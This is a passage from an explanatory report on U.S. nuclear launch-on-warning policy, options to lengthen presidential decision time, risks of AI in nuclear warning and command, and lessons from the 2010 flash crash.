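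Waiting would also slow retaliation somewhat, since submarines take about ten minutes longer than ICBMs to fire. The delay would matter if Russia had held back some missiles and the United States could destroy them on the ground. But American ICBMs would take about half an hour to arrive, and Russian radars would detect them on the way, so Russia could launch those missiles before they were hit. Submarines firing from closer range might even hit them sooner than ICBMs would.

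The most serious loss would be the ability to give an order. If the attack killed the president or cut the links to the submarines, surviving weapons might be useless for some time. Chambers and colleagues take this danger seriously, but they propose a command system that can survive an attack, which would solve the problem without launching on warning.

If American submarines and their communications survive, a president loses fairly little by waiting, and the case for keeping the option to launch before impact depends on how well it deters an attack. Chambers and colleagues accept that Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became much better at finding submarines. An attacker willing to accept retaliation from the submarines might not be deterred by 450 more warheads. The option would deter more if the attacker expected the United States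 to surrender after losing its ICBMs, because a prompt launch would leave no time to bargain.

If a deliberate attack and a mistaken launch would be equally disastrous, the option is worth having only if:

**the reduction in the yearly chance of a deliberate attack > the yearly chance that the option causes a mistaken launch**

Suppose the chance of a massive Russian attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and having the option to launch before impact reduces that chance by a tenth. The option then does more good than harm only if it causes a mistaken launch less than once in 100,000 years. If it halved the chance of an attack, the limit would be once in 20,000 years. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a few decades of false alarms cannot show that mistaken launches are that rare. Defenders of the option therefore need to believe either that it greatly reduces the chance of an attack or that the safeguards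 are much better than anyone can prove from the record.

### The study's four ways to relieve the pressure

Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of launching before impact but make a hurried mistake less likely. They identify four ways to reduce the time pressure and recommend the first three. The times in the table are estimates based on Blair's timeline.

| Approach | Examples | Time gained | Main cost or risk |
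|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more time | Better sensors, earlier intelligence of an attack | Up to 1 minute from sensors, perhaps 5 from intelligence | Leaders may misread an adversary's preparations |
| Use the time better | Exercises for advisers, a crisis handbook, clearer displays | None | Senior officials' time |
| Reduce the need to hurry | Mobile ICBMs, more submarines at sea, stronger command links | Possibly hours | Money and political opposition |
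| Remove the prompt option | A change of policy, de-alerting | Hours or days | Weaker deterrence |

Better sensors can add very little warning time, because satellites already detect a launch after about a minute and nothing can lengthen the missile's flight. Chambers and colleagues suggest giving priority to preventing false alarms instead, for example by protecting the warning system from hackers.

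Intelligence could help more by showing that an adversary was preparing to attack. If the president and advisers were already on the line when the missiles took off, they could save the five minutes that Blair allows for reaching them:

**27 − 5 − 10 = 12 minutes**

However, the same intelligence would make a false alarm more convincing. In the calculation about Petrov's alarm, an identical display was far more alarming in a crisis than on an ordinary night. Chambers and colleagues think this risk is manageable because the intelligence would prompt only planning and discussion. The intelligence itself would prompt nothing more, but people would still remember it when a warning arrived.

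The cheapest proposals are those for using the time better. Chambers and colleagues suggest a handbook that describes each nuclear-armed adversary, the decisions a war might require and the information a president would want for each decision. Advisers could also take part in a yearly exercise, with a former elected official playing the president if necessary. Busy officials might attend only once and generalize too much from that one scenario, and leaks about a poor performance could be embarrassing. These problems seem small compared with the risk of advisers having to learn the procedure during an attack.

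Making nuclear forces more survivable does the most to reduce the pressure to launch before impact while keeping the option to do so. Mobile ICBMs are hard to target, so a president would have less reason to fire them early. The Obama administration considered them for this purpose and decided against them. Chambers and colleagues warn that adding them to the current program could be disruptive and costly, and that Americans have long disliked the idea. In a crisis, the United States could also send more submarines to sea and put bombers back on alert, but an adversary might see either step as preparation for an attack.

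### De-alerting

De-alerting is a physical or procedural change that makes a nuclear weapon take longer to launch. Proposals would typically add many hours or days, enough time to discover almost any false alarm. They would also prevent a president from launching quickly, regardless of what warning systems showed.

The United States already aims its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime so that one launched by accident would land in the water. Crews can change the targets quickly, so this practice hardly delays a launch, and it offers no protection if a president orders a launch because of a false alarm.

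The main objection to de-alerting is that it could cause a race to put the weapons back on alert in a crisis, because each side would want its missiles ready before the other's. If re-alerting took 24 hours, Russia would know that the United States could not promptly launch its ICBMs in response to an attack within that day, so it might feel pressure to attack before the time ran out. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and an Obama administration review in 2010 both rejected de-alerting, and Chambers and colleagues agree.

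But the objection depends on how much Russia would gain by attacking early. The ICBMs are just as easy to destroy in their silos whether they are on alert or not. By attacking during those 24 hours, Russia would only avoid the risk that the missiles would be launched before its warheads hit them, and it would still face retaliation from the submarines. That seems a weak reason to start a nuclear war, unless Russia already believed that war was inevitable.

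A race to put hundreds of missiles back on alert could be dangerous even if it didn't tempt anyone to attack. It would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis earlier and might look like preparation for a first strike. Chambers and colleagues also expect crews to lose skill if they no longer train for daily alert, which would make mistakes more likely when they rushed to return the missiles to service.

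If Russia de-alerted too, both countries would have less to fear from a mistake by the other. Chambers and colleagues find a joint agreement more attractive, but Russia has shown little interest and relies more heavily on land-based missiles. The agreement would also need inspections to verify how long a launch would take. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first Minuteman missiles would need hours to launch because of safety measures. According to the National Security Archive, crews could have launched them immediately.

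### Ending launch on warning by directive

A president could instead order the forces to plan on riding out an attack, without changing the missiles. In Blair's timeline the president has to decide by minute 17. Waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions would delay the decision to minute 27 or later, so the directive would add at least ten minutes. It could add hours or days if the president trusted the submarines to survive.

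A directive would cost almost nothing, and the president could issue it immediately. But the next president could cancel it just as easily, or the same president could ignore it during an alarm. To make it harder to ignore, commanders would have to remove prompt launch from the war plans, the conference scripts and the crews' training.

The main reply is that adversaries would learn from a public directive that they could attack the silos without facing a prompt response. A secret directive might preserve their uncertainty, but Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that they would find out about it. A secret directive would also not reassure Russia and China.

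A secret directive would still protect against an American mistake, which is the critics' main concern. It would also reduce the danger while preserving more of the deterrent effect than de-alerting would, since an adversary watching the silos would see no change. But hundreds of officers would have to know about the new plans for the protection to be real, which would make the secret harder to keep.

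### Retiring the silo missiles

Without ICBMs in silos, a president would have no missiles to save by launching before impact. The seven-minute deadline would disappear, and the president could take hours or days to respond with submarines. An attack on Washington could still create pressure to send an order before the president died. In 1970, Nitze listed moving "entirely to sea" as one alternative to launching on warning.

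The main argument for keeping the silos is that they give an attacker too many targets. To aim two warheads at each of the 450 silos, Russia would need 900, more than half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty let each country deploy. Without the silos, Chambers and colleagues warn, an attacker could try to destroy all American strategic forces by hitting a small set of targets. They also note that ICBMs are relatively cheap to operate.

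That small set would have to include all the submarines at sea, which nobody can currently find. The argument for the silos is therefore mainly that they insure against a breakthrough in detecting submarines or a technical fault that disables many submarine missiles at once. This insurance has some value, because replacing the ICBMs would take many years. But the ICBMs could provide it without a plan to launch them on warning, since the attacker would have to use the same 900 warheads either way.

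Critics can add that the silos draw those warheads to the United States, and that an attack on them would cause hundreds of nuclear explosions in the middle of the country. Defenders would answer that such a large attack is much harder to contemplate or to mistake for a limited strike.

### Requiring a second person's consent

A rule requiring another official, such as the vice president or the secretary of defense, to agree to a launch would use part of the decision window rather than lengthen it. If finding and consulting that person took two minutes, the president's seven minutes would fall to five.

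Requiring two people to approve a launch is meant to make a bad decision less likely. About two-thirds of the participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation launched. If two people each had a two-thirds chance of approving a launch and decided independently, both would approve it 44 percent of the time. In practice, the second person would hear the same briefing from the same officers under the same pressure. If one of them found it convincing, the other probably would too, and the rule would help much less.

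The rule would also make a justified launch less likely. If each person independently had a 90 percent chance of approving one, both would approve it 81 percent of the time. An attack might also kill the second person or cut the telephone line. A list of substitutes would reduce that problem, but working through it would take more time.

Some bills in Congress would restrict only the first use of nuclear weapons, when there should be time to consult. This avoids most of the objections but does little about false alarms. A president responding to a false alarm believes the enemy has already fired, so an exception for retaliation would seem to apply. To cover false alarms, the law would have to require proof of an attack, such as a confirmed nuclear explosion, before the exception took effect.

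Supporters of a legal requirement have a stronger argument when there is more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on launch authority, lists the "fragility of norms" as a problem. Officers and advisers may expect a president to consult them, but the president doesn't need their agreement. A legal requirement would protect against a reckless order on an ordinary day, which none of the proposals for a longer warning would do.

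### Sharing warning data with rivals

Sharing sensor data would mainly help the other country's leaders. If Russia could see what American sensors detected, its officers might recognize a false alarm sooner. They could also identify a real launch that was not an attack, such as the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Sharing data would not lengthen a missile's flight, but it might save several minutes of checking, or prevent the alarm if notice of a launch reached the radar crew.

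Chambers and colleagues mention the long-standing proposal to help Russia improve its warning system as one way to reduce the risk of a Russian mistake, but they don't develop it. Sharing data from American sensors could cost little, since the sensors already exist. But the data might show what those sensors can and cannot detect, which an attacker could exploit.

Trust is the harder problem, because a country would send its rival data showing no launch whether or not it was about to attack. A Russian officer who feared an attack would therefore have little reason to believe an American feed that showed no launch. The feed would be more useful if Russia had compared it with its own sensors for years and could detect tampering. It could also help when both countries feared an attack by a third, because the one sharing its data would have less reason to lie.

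Helping Russia build its own sensors would avoid much of this problem, because Russian officers could trust equipment they controlled. But better warning would also make it easier for Russia to launch before impact. The United States would have to decide whether it was more worried about a Russian leader with poor information or one who could more easily launch early.

### American policy and the new ICBMs in late 2026

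The last formal statement of American policy is the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The review states that the United States can launch nuclear forces during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, and that American forces are "postured to withstand an initial attack." The wording is close to that of Reagan's 1981 directive, which also left a president free to launch on warning.

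The department rejects the description of ICBMs as on "hair trigger" alert, citing the many controls on them. It adds that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. That is consistent with Chambers and colleagues' view that a massive surprise attack is the least likely case, but it doesn't resolve the critics' concern about a false warning of such an attack. The review also opposes further de-alerting, on the ground that it could give adversaries more incentive to attack.

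In 2024 the president issued new guidance on using nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense described it to Congress in the *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). According to the Arms Control Association, that report allows for a larger force in the future but otherwise largely follows the 2022 review.

In 2026, the Trump administration chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which was still unfinished in early August. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in charge, reportedly wanted to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible. The Arms Control Association argues that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can reach theirs. Dropping it could therefore give Russian and Chinese leaders more reason to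 wait. Colby also reportedly wanted more options for regional nuclear war, which the association opposes because it thinks they would make nuclear war more likely.

The Air Force plans to keep ICBMs in silos for decades. Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, ran so far over budget and schedule that the Pentagon had to review the program in 2024. The Pentagon let it continue but revoked approval for engineering development. Losey (2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*) reported that officials expected a new decision by the end of 2026. On December 5, Wolfe (2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*) reported that approval was near but had not yet come.

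The Sentinel program had assembled an inert missile upright, Stassis (2026) reported in September in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. But new cost figures were not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. GAO has also found software delays in the program and risks in keeping Minuteman missiles longer (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*).

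Most of the extra cost comes from construction. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to build 450 new ones, and Hadley reports that up to 120 could be on land it doesn't yet own. Chambers and colleagues had recommended a design that would allow for a mobile version if the silos became too vulnerable. Unless the Air Force builds a mobile version, Sentinel will sit in fixed positions that adversaries know, and presidents will face the same deadline for deciding whether to launch as they do with Minuteman.

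## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning and command

The deadline is likely to remain for decades, so military planners have good reason to look for faster ways to assess a warning. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help officers assess warnings faster and catch some false alarms, but it could also introduce errors that nobody has time to notice.

Whether AI helps depends on the task. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI could make maintenance and operational planning more efficient, but warns that some of its risks come from the nature of machine learning, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In slides for a conference of Pugwash, a scientists' group that works on nuclear disarmament, Lin (2025) adds that each function of nuclear command would use AI differently, and that adding AI does not necessarily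 improve or harm a function.

### Where AI could enter the timeline

| Use of AI | Effect on the president's time | Publicly known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensor data | Could add up to three minutes | A contractor was developing software for the Space Force in 2024 |
| Combining many sources | Could add part of the same three minutes | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in September |
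| Summarizing the situation for a leader | Could add less than a minute | Strategic Command uses AI to interpret data |
| Drafting options | Would probably take time away | Some advocates want AI to help choose options |
| Releasing weapons | Would take all of it away | No government has announced a plan to let AI do this |

Warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track missiles, and human operators interpret the results. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the contractor Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

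In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch at minute 1 and the warning teams report their confidence at minute 4. Faster filtering could save no more than those three minutes, which would lengthen the decision window to:

**27 − 7 − 10 = 10 minutes**

To save all three minutes, the teams would have to accept the software's answer without checking it. AI would also do little to shorten the five minutes it takes to reach the president and connect the advisers.

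The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that merges radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. DIU describes the software in its request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defense.

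DIU wants new data to reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. The software would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but must cope with bursts of 5 gigabytes. It would produce displays for operators and feed data directly to automated command-and-control systems. Its alerts should suit analysts who take part in each step, people who only supervise, or fully automated workflows.

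DIU describes no role for this software in launching nuclear weapons, but data about missile threats could easily inform nuclear warning as well. Companies had until September 24 to respond, so a working system is probably some way off. The five-second limit would make little difference to a president, because people account for most of the delay between detection and briefing.

Less is public about AI in the later steps. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large amounts of data. In June, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, with more effort going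 into intelligence analysis, planning and office work, including support for operations in Iran.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Strategic Command can use AI every day to analyze data without building AI into the systems that warn of an attack or transmit a launch order. But an analysis written with AI can still end up in a briefing.

The head of Strategic Command has about a minute to brief the president, so a better summary from AI could save only part of that minute. Having AI draft new options would probably add time, because someone would have to explain them. At 30 seconds each, four extra options would use two of the president's seven minutes. A president who waited for impact before responding would have more use for the extra options.

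Automatic release would leave the president no decision to make after a warning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for a version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Lowther and McGiffin argue that newer weapons leave too little time for a human response, so a machine should guarantee retaliation. As with Perimeter, that guarantee could let a president wait, but only if the machine also waited for proof of an attack.

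Any time AI saves would give the president longer to decide only if planners reserved it for that purpose. The Arms Control Association warns that faster processing can encourage a faster pace of operations, which would leave people less time to oversee decisions and plans.

### What better software might catch

Supporters of AI in warning systems have a reasonable case. Satellites and radars collect more data than analysts can examine in a crisis, and software could search all of it. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles, or spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

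A program that compared NORAD's displays with its sensors could have flagged the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 within seconds. But ordinary error checks could have done the same, and officers noticed the contradiction within minutes. On June 3, 1980, procedure kept the alarm going long after they had noticed it.

The 1983 alarm is a better case for machine learning. A system trained on years of data showing sunlight reflecting off high clouds might have learned to ignore it. But the Soviet satellite system had been in service for only nine months, so its engineers might not have had examples of such reflections.

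Software that filters warning data might have made the 1995 false alarm more convincing. The Norwegian research rocket matched an American submarine-launched missile in altitude and range, so software that classified objects by how they flew could have labeled it a missile with high confidence. Software could also have matched the rocket to Norway's launch notice, if someone had entered the notice.

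AI could also help protect the command system from hackers, an area where Scharre and Depp say progress has continued. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack. Using AI to find security holes before an opponent does would therefore reduce this danger without placing AI between warning sensors and leaders.

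### Why nobody can fully test it

AI systems learn from examples, but no country has ever detected a large nuclear attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that a system trained on other kinds of crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one, because each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved.

Developers can simulate attacks instead. If a system detected 1,000 simulated attacks without missing any, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would be:

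**1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3 percent**

That bound applies to real attacks only if they resemble the simulated ones, and an adversary would try to make its attack look different.

There are far more examples of harmless events, so developers can measure false alarms better than missed attacks. They still have to decide what a confidence score means. Suppose they test the software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it is right 99 times out of 100 when it reports 99 percent confidence. In service, attacks are much rarer than in the test. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 10,000, the same score implies:

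**1/10,000 × 99 ≈ 1/100**

The real chance of an attack is therefore about 1 percent, although the screen shows 99 percent. If a crisis had raised the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 100, the same score would imply about 50 percent. An officer can't interpret the score without some idea of how likely an attack was beforehand.

Software could estimate the risk of an attack, but its estimate would depend on the data people gave it. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and the resulting bias contributed to the Soviet alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983.

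In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp argued that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used. Part of his reasoning would be easy to program as a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but his knowledge of the software's weaknesses would be harder to replace. Petrov doubted the alert partly because it had passed every check too easily, and an officer may have no comparable way to judge a machine-learning system whose reasoning is opaque.

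DIU asks for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. These would help most if officers could trace an alert to a particular sensor within a minute or two. A written explanation is less reliable because a system that has misread the data can still produce a plausible one.

Combining sources could also weaken dual phenomenology, the two-sensor check. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report on a given night. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on one night in a million. If shared software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both falsely show an attack the same night, a false confirmation becomes about 100 times as likely. Officers could catch the error if they still had separate feeds from the sensors, as some did in November 1979.

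### Persuasive errors and too much information

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American military wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

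Biddle's title overstates the evidence, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have started a war. The case is still a useful warning because a false report passed from one analyst to people planning a military operation, and they had much longer than seven minutes to catch it.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without any false reports. Ordinary human weaknesses could be enough, they argue, if machines amplified them. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack, an interpretation the data don't support.

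They are especially concerned about psychic numbing, the tendency for concern not to keep pace with the number of victims. Their evidence comes from the survey about an imaginary war with Iran, in which 31.6 percent of respondents supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent supported one that would kill 2 million. With about 1,480 people in each group, the four-point gap is probably larger than chance would produce, but it is very small for 20 times as many victims.

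Software that drafts options could also produce the decoy effect by accident, because a program asked for a full range of strikes might include a few extreme ones that no adviser would recommend. When respondents saw the smaller and larger strikes together, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, although support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent.

Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information cannot by itself make a leader give suffering its proper weight. They also expect warnings, images and interpretations to arrive faster than people can absorb them. That seems likely if many systems send alerts separately, but good software could also reduce the number of messages. Their survey did not test either possibility, because no participants used AI. A useful experiment would give some participants AI summaries and others the original reports, then compare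 their decisions.

### Whether automation makes threats more believable

The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied a different danger, that a government might automate nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. If two countries can destroy each other, a threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine can make the threat more believable, because the leader can no longer back out. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

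*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports experiments that use a scenario set in 2030, after an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

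The first experiment used 800 British adults in September 2023, and the second used about 1,060 in February 2024. In the second experiment, participants were no longer told outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the contrast less stark. Each member of the public saw only one of the two versions, but 117 members of Parliament (MPs), surveyed in October 2024, saw both in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz give the MPs' results in an earlier draft of the study.

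| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No clear change |
| Willingness to defy it | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No clear change |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat under Putin's control. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported defiance, depending on the version of the threat.

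The MPs' answers cast doubt on the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 percent without automation and 39.1 percent with it, yet they were less willing to defy Russia when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down if it faced a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

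The effect on MPs is also small. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, and the change on the study's seven-point scale was 0.18. An explicit automated threat moved the MPs by 0.56 points compared with a vague threat, but an explicit threat without automation moved them by 0.39, so most of the effect came from making the threat explicit.

A real government would also have trouble convincing anyone that the machine was switched on. The participants didn't have to judge this, because intelligence agencies in the scenario had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken the threat, although they think even partial belief might be enough. The threatening government could exploit that doubt by announcing an automated system and secretly leaving it off.

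If the system were on, it would put its owner at risk too. Suppose that during a crisis it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking some other flight for a NATO attack. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be:

**1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3 percent**

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the skeptical case that political leaders would never give the most important decision of their lives to a machine. The Soviet leaders' decision not to adopt an automatic mode for Perimeter supports this. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances, but only to people. The skeptics are probably right about automatic launch in normal times. They also doubt that a leader would consult AI, but this argument is weaker because the leader's staff may already have used AI.

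### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. According to a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from it.

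The United States had already made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits it to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover a warning assessment or a briefing, whereas the statement with China covers only the decision itself. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022.

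The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes a similar recommendation in the first version of an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, from February 2023. The United States left the recommendation out of the revised version that November.

Congress stated as policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This statement is weaker than a ban with penalties, and it concerns carrying out the decision more than the information used to make it. In 2023, some members of Congress had proposed banning federal spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

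Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to human control. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, has not. Chatham House proposes extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

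The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear strike, but finds that regulation is falling behind the technology. Even a treaty would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two command centers with identical equipment might run very different software, and a government could change the software after the inspectors left.

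### When a person decides but software sets the terms

A president could make the final decision alone and still depend on software for almost everything that informs it. One program might have classified the missiles, another calculated the confidence level, and a third helped write the options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what meaningful human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that people need it to keep up.

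A promise to keep a human in control of nuclear launches doesn't ensure that the person will catch the software's mistakes. Suppose software reports a convincing false attack once every 100 years. If the people who receive these reports accept 95 percent of them, they will order a mistaken launch about once every 105 years. If they have independent evidence and reject 95 percent of the reports, they will order a mistaken launch about once every 2,000 years.

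Experiments on automation bias suggest that training and experience affect which of these cases is closer to the truth. Time also matters, because an officer who has a second source of data but no time to look at it is in much the same position as an officer who has no second source.

Defenders of the existing promises can reply that the promises were never meant to solve this problem. They are worth keeping because they rule out the worst arrangement, in which nobody can stop a mistaken launch, and because they are simple enough that rivals could agree on them. However, the American promise about "informing" decisions would need more detail to be useful, since it does not specify whether a person must inspect the sensor data or can simply approve a summary.

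### Fail-safe reviews and other safeguards

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimize the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Reviewers would examine the launch system as well as intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and other areas where AI could influence a decision.

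Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgment was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also points out that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and officials don't understand advanced AI. A review by both groups could find problems that neither would notice alone.

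Frequent updates would make such reviews harder. DIU favors companies that can automatically retrain and deploy their software. If operators updated a system every month and reviewers examined it every five years, the reviewers would see only one in 60 versions. Each update would need its own tests, and operators would need a way to restore the previous version quickly.

Secrecy also limits what a review can achieve. A government would be unlikely to show a rival the weaknesses in its command system, so a review would do more to prevent that government's own mistakes than to reassure others. Governments could still share their methods, such as how they test software against old false alarms, without sharing the results.

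Slovic and Lin call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure to act. In a warning center, this could mean keeping direct sensor feeds separate from the AI assessment and having officers record their own judgment before they see the software's, which would take a few seconds. Exercises could include confident but wrong AI reports, which would show commanders how often their staff noticed the errors.

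A stricter rule would allow AI to be used to lower confidence in an attack report but never to raise it. Software could alert officers to a faulty sensor or a rocket launch announced in advance, but only people reading separate sensors could increase confidence in the report. An adversary might try to trick the software into classifying a real attack as a false alarm. The officers would still see the original data, however, and if they were fooled too, the submarines could still retaliate.

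## Contests at machine speed: the 2010 market crash and rivalry between AI systems

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes, already down about 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Automated programs did much of the trading, each reacting in fractions of a second to what the others had just done. A contest between states or companies that use AI could look more like this crash than like a missile attack, which brings one alarm and one deadline. The crash is therefore a useful starting point for asking which nuclear lessons hold at machine tempo, a pace too fast for people to follow step by step.

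### How trading programs fed the fall

The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) combines its findings on the crash with those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. an institutional investor started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in share prices. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price.

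That setting made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, so the selling program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700. In 14 seconds shortly before the low, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

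Other programs looked for price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit." Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the focus on the large sale. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the company called the orders legitimate and noted that they made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while they were running. These figures don't contradict the regulators' account, because a share of volume is a poor measure of the pressure on prices when much of that volume is traders passing the same contracts back and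 forth.

### Five seconds without a trade

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard exists because of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one.

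According to CME Group, trading resumed at 1056.75, slightly above the last price, and the contract reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4 percent. Buyers might have returned even without the pause, since prices were low and no disaster had occurred. A single case can't rule that out.

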